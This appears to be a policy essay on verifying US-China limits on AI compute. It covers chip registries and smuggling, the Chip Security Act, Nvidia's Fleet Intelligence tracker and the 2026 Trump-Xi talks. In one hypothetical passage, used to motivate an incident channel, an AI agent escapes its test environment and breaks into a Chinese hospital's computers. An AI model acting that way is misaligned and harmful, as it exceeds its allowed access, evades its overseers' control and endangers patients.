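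AI chips typically stay in commercial use for only a few years, often because newer ones are cheaper to run. A government with a secret project could ignore that cost and keep using the old ones. Rapid replacement would put large numbers of cheap, working, unmonitored chips on the second-hand market. MIRI's draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. Without such a rule, a monitoring period could make the problem worse.

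Barnett rates how easily governments could undo various setbacks. If someone learns to defeat a monitoring system, he considers the setback reversible, because engineers can repair or replace the system. He thinks it would be difficult to track down chips that have spread widely, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the development of a dangerous model. These are one researcher's judgements, and he also helped write MIRI's draft treaty. But if he is right, waiting improves monitoring, which governments could also improve later, while allowing changes that are much harder to undo.

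### Whether an announced registry would drive chips into hiding

A state that might want undeclared chips later has a reason to set them aside before the baseline declaration, and announcing a registry two years ahead would give it two years to do so. Commercial owners may also hide chips if they expect the authorities to switch off or move them.

Barnett expects that states might stockpile compute before a ban in this way. He argues from incentives, and there seems to be no public data showing it. The nearest evidence is chip smuggling under the export controls. In late 2023, soon after the United States tightened the rules, CNAS thought that smuggling was still fairly limited. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. When the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, smugglers moved more than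 $1 billion of AI chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted that restriction in July.

Buyers can respond to a change in the rules within months, and dealers can move very large numbers of chips without official records. But export controls removed the legal supply, which a registry would not do. Chip production also rose quickly between 2024 and 2025, so smuggling would probably have grown even if the rules had not changed. Most buyers wanted the chips for ordinary work. Selling them is legal inside China, so the dealers advertised openly, whereas a state hiding chips from inspectors would not.

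Governments could reduce the risk by counting chips before they announce anything. Sales records already exist, so an owner can't avoid them by acting after the announcement. Intelligence agencies could independently estimate a rival's stock at the same time. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would go to the largest data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. These steps wouldn't recover chips that smugglers have already moved, but owners would benefit much less from the warning an announcement gives them.

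### What a count says about intent

An untraced chip may belong to a small cloud company that has never published its purchases, and most smuggled chips probably went to firms that wanted to train models or rent out computing power. Neither total shows that a government is preparing a secret program, and Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet. The totals could also understate the risk, because a state could plan to cheat with chips that everyone knows it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers rent theirs.

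In the example above, the number of untraced chips would pass 19 million even if nobody hid any, so growth alone can look like concealment. The share of chips without a known owner would be a better signal. If that share rose well above 22% in one country soon after a registry was announced, while analysts were searching as hard as before, rivals would have some reason for suspicion. They would still have to find out whether the government had bought the chips or private owners were hiding them from the government too.

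## What governments and AI companies have done so far

At the end of 2026, the AI monitoring proposal closest to becoming law was an American measure to enforce export controls on China. In the preceding months, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents. Published accounts of their talks mention no limit on either country's AI development and no way for either country to check the other's chips.

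### Tracking chips that leave the United States

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, to require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

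Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By November 2026 the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final text, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

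How much the Chip Security Act would reveal about exported chips depends on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which the department could choose from several mechanisms, including inspections and signals that verify a chip's location. A written statement from the company holding the chips might also be enough, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location signals could support a fairly good registry of exported chips, but written statements would do little to expose a company willing to lie.

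The committee's version is also slow. The department would have a year to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would then have until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to. The stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until the end of 2030, if at all. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, one chip could by then do work that took 81 chips four years earlier. The department could act sooner, and the final text may differ, although Eastland reports that negotiators changed the bill very little. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips before it.

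A registry for a mutual limit would have to include chips in the United States, but this bill covers only chips that are sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. If the United States keeps its present share of the world's AI compute, the bill would leave out nearly three-quarters of new capacity, including most of the data centers that the Chinese government would want to know about.

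The bill could still make a later agreement easier to verify. Less smuggling would mean fewer hidden chips in China, and an optional clause would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty. But the United States would own the record, and sharing it with China would reveal where American allies keep their computing power.

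The export controls set limits before verification was in place, although the United States imposed them without China's agreement. Lawmakers introduced the tracking bill more than two years after the United States barred sales of its best chips to China. The large-scale smuggling that followed the ban is a recent example of how many AI chips can get past a limit when monitoring is weak. A treaty might reduce smuggling, since both governments would have agreed to it and could prosecute smugglers at home, but only if both wanted it to work.

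American support for tracking chips is weak evidence of support for mutual limits. A senator who wants to know whether Nvidia's chips have reached China may not want to let Chinese inspectors count chips in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how pressure for tighter controls grew after reports that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. Beijing denies the allegation.

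Another bill would apply to AI development inside the United States. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to be able to slow a similar activity. Such audits would give American officials practice in recognising this kind of development, which is among the hardest tasks in verification. But the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and China would learn nothing from a domestic audit unless the two governments arranged to share the results.

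Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech* claims that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support an international treaty, though it names no official who holds this view. That view would be a good reason to fund better tools. Public money supports some of this work, since a government-funded red team is testing Lucid Computing's monitoring system and the Chip Security Act would require a study of stronger chip mechanisms. Both are much narrower than the research program IFP wants.

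### Why China might refuse an American monitor

Nvidia has begun tracking some of its chips without waiting for a law to require it. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Its stated aim is to fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

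In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, a government that waits for the industry to declare a tool feasible may wait longer than necessary. But locating a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than locating those of a state trying to deceive the system.

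Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on the customer's servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Customers can use the results to show US export officials what equipment they have and where it is. Newer chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program is open source, so customers can read its code, but that Nvidia had not said when the requirement to use it would start. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

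The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. If each has the computing power of one or two H100s, that is about 0.5 to 1% of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

China objected to such features before Nvidia introduced this tool. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. Free Times links the episode to a wider Chinese distrust of Western verification technology.

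The regulator may have been sincerely worried, but China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese government could reasonably refuse a tool like Fleet Intelligence even if it accepted the idea of mutual monitoring. The data would go to an American company subject to American law, and China would learn nothing about American chips in return. A list of chip locations could help an enemy choose targets. Chinese engineers could read the code of the program running on their own servers, but could not see what Nvidia's cloud service did with the data or be sure that the chip's built-in software had no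 hidden functions. The American government would probably have the same objections to a Huawei monitor in an American data center.

Joint design could answer several of these objections. The two governments could agree on one device, install it on both countries' chips and receive the same reports from it. The device could sit outside the chip and have no means of switching the chip off. The governments could also make more devices than they needed and let each side take apart a random sample. As with checks of a chip registry, a small sample would probably expose widespread tampering, if engineers could recognise an altered device. Chinese manufacturers would have to take part, since a device that worked only with Nvidia's chips would miss a growing part of China's capacity.

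Designing a device jointly would take longer than using an existing American tool, and each side would learn the device's weaknesses. American engineers would be sharing knowledge of chip security with a country whose chipmaking their own government is trying to hold back. The greater difficulty may be that the US government is introducing location tracking to use against China in their trade dispute. If Chinese officials see the technology that way, they may distrust a jointly designed version too.

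### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump came to his September summit with Xi Jinping opposed to new rules. On 24 September he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. He used the September visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can favour human control without wanting to slow down. Xi's reported remarks do not show whether China would slow its own development if the United States did the same.

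The day after Trump's remark, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report.

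Such a channel could prevent mistaken retaliation. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, but China would have no independent way to confirm this. An agreement to preserve and share the agent's records would give China some evidence and be a modest start on verification.

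Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue between the US and China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This does not rule out every kind of limit on AI, because a treaty between two countries need not create a global authority. But an international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with his statement.

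Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could help with a later agreement that limits models by what they can do, because the two sides would already have discussed how to measure those capabilities. But exchanging methods does not require either government to let the other test its models.

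Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism and that Trump spoke against global AI regulation while in Shenzhen.

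The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The term could mean a limit on training, a way of checking compliance, or only a statement of principles. In the same appearance, Trump promised to keep pushing to build data centers in the United States.

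Bessent gave one example that day, saying that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. AsiaOne quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would limit how the two countries use AI, and they appear to have agreed to it without any way to verify it. Verification would be difficult because an outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer made the decision or took two seconds to approve a machine's choice.

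Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and its safety tests with the UK AI Security Institute could help outsiders learn what systems the company is building and how dangerous they are. But these measures alone would not let a foreign government confirm how many chips the company uses or whether it has declared all its training runs.

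Most laboratories rent their chips and could not offer that confirmation alone. The building's owner would have to admit the inspectors and install the network taps, and other tenants might object. Cooperation from the five American companies that control most of the world's AI compute therefore matters at least as much as cooperation from the laboratories.

Of those five, only Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The other signers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI and Trump. The one-page document says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Trump called it morally binding.

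*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the accord is not effective, verifiable or enforceable, because nothing in it legally compels signers to change their behaviour or reduces the commercial pressure to keep testing more advanced systems. By law, companies' agreements with the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, where the article's writer worked, must meet all three conditions. The article also compares the accord with the more detailed voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

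The firmest wording in the accord is a promise that the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a common format for recording chips and training runs, which would let auditors compare companies and give a later treaty something to start from. The accord does not require this, and a company that acted alone would bear the cost and risk exposing its secrets while its competitors waited.

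### First steps, or a substitute for limits

| Step | What outsiders could learn | Who would receive the information | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Whether exported chips have gone to forbidden places | US government | Helps to restrict China's supply of chips |
| Fleet Intelligence | The identity and location of some chips abroad | Nvidia and US export officials | Helps to restrict China's supply of chips |
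| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Whatever each government chooses to report | Both governments | No reported limit |
| Promise on military decisions | No announced way to check | Unclear | Restricts military use, not development |
| White House accord | The results of any audits | Unclear | No binding limit |

A hopeful observer could see these steps as the early stages of building verification before setting limits. The promise on military decisions and the incident channel resemble parts of the first two stages of MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty. Within eight weeks, Trump went from resisting guardrails to announcing them, and Congress seems likely to require the first large system for tracking AI chips.

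The steps that would give either side evidence about the other are still missing. The published accounts of the September and November talks mention no declarations of chips or data centers and no advance notice of large training runs, all of which come early in MIRI's plan. The American tracking system covers only chips abroad and reports only to Americans.

The talks may therefore be a substitute for limits. They let both leaders tell a worried public that they are dealing with the danger while their companies keep building. Trump's promise of more data centers, Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead, and the new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting all fit this interpretation. American officials in 1959 understood that how talks failed could affect public relations, and talks with no agreed goal are even easier to continue for appearances.

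On the public evidence, the talks look more like crisis management than preparation for limits, though that does not make them a pretence. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, about five weeks before they initialled the test ban treaty. The hotline was useful, although it provided no way to verify anything and did not commit either side to a treaty. An observer could not have told from the hotline alone that a treaty was so close.

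Governments' conduct over a few months is also a poor guide because they don't publish all their work. American and Chinese intelligence agencies could be studying how to count each other's chips, and officials could be discussing limits in private. Public positions can change quickly, as Trump's did between September and November. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both houses, and many of its members have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

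Some fairly modest steps would be better evidence that the two governments are preparing for limits. They could appoint a joint group of engineers to test one monitoring device, or exchange confidential totals of the AI chips in each country. The United States could also apply its location rules to chips at home. Each step would require a government to accept some scrutiny, which neither has publicly offered in these talks.
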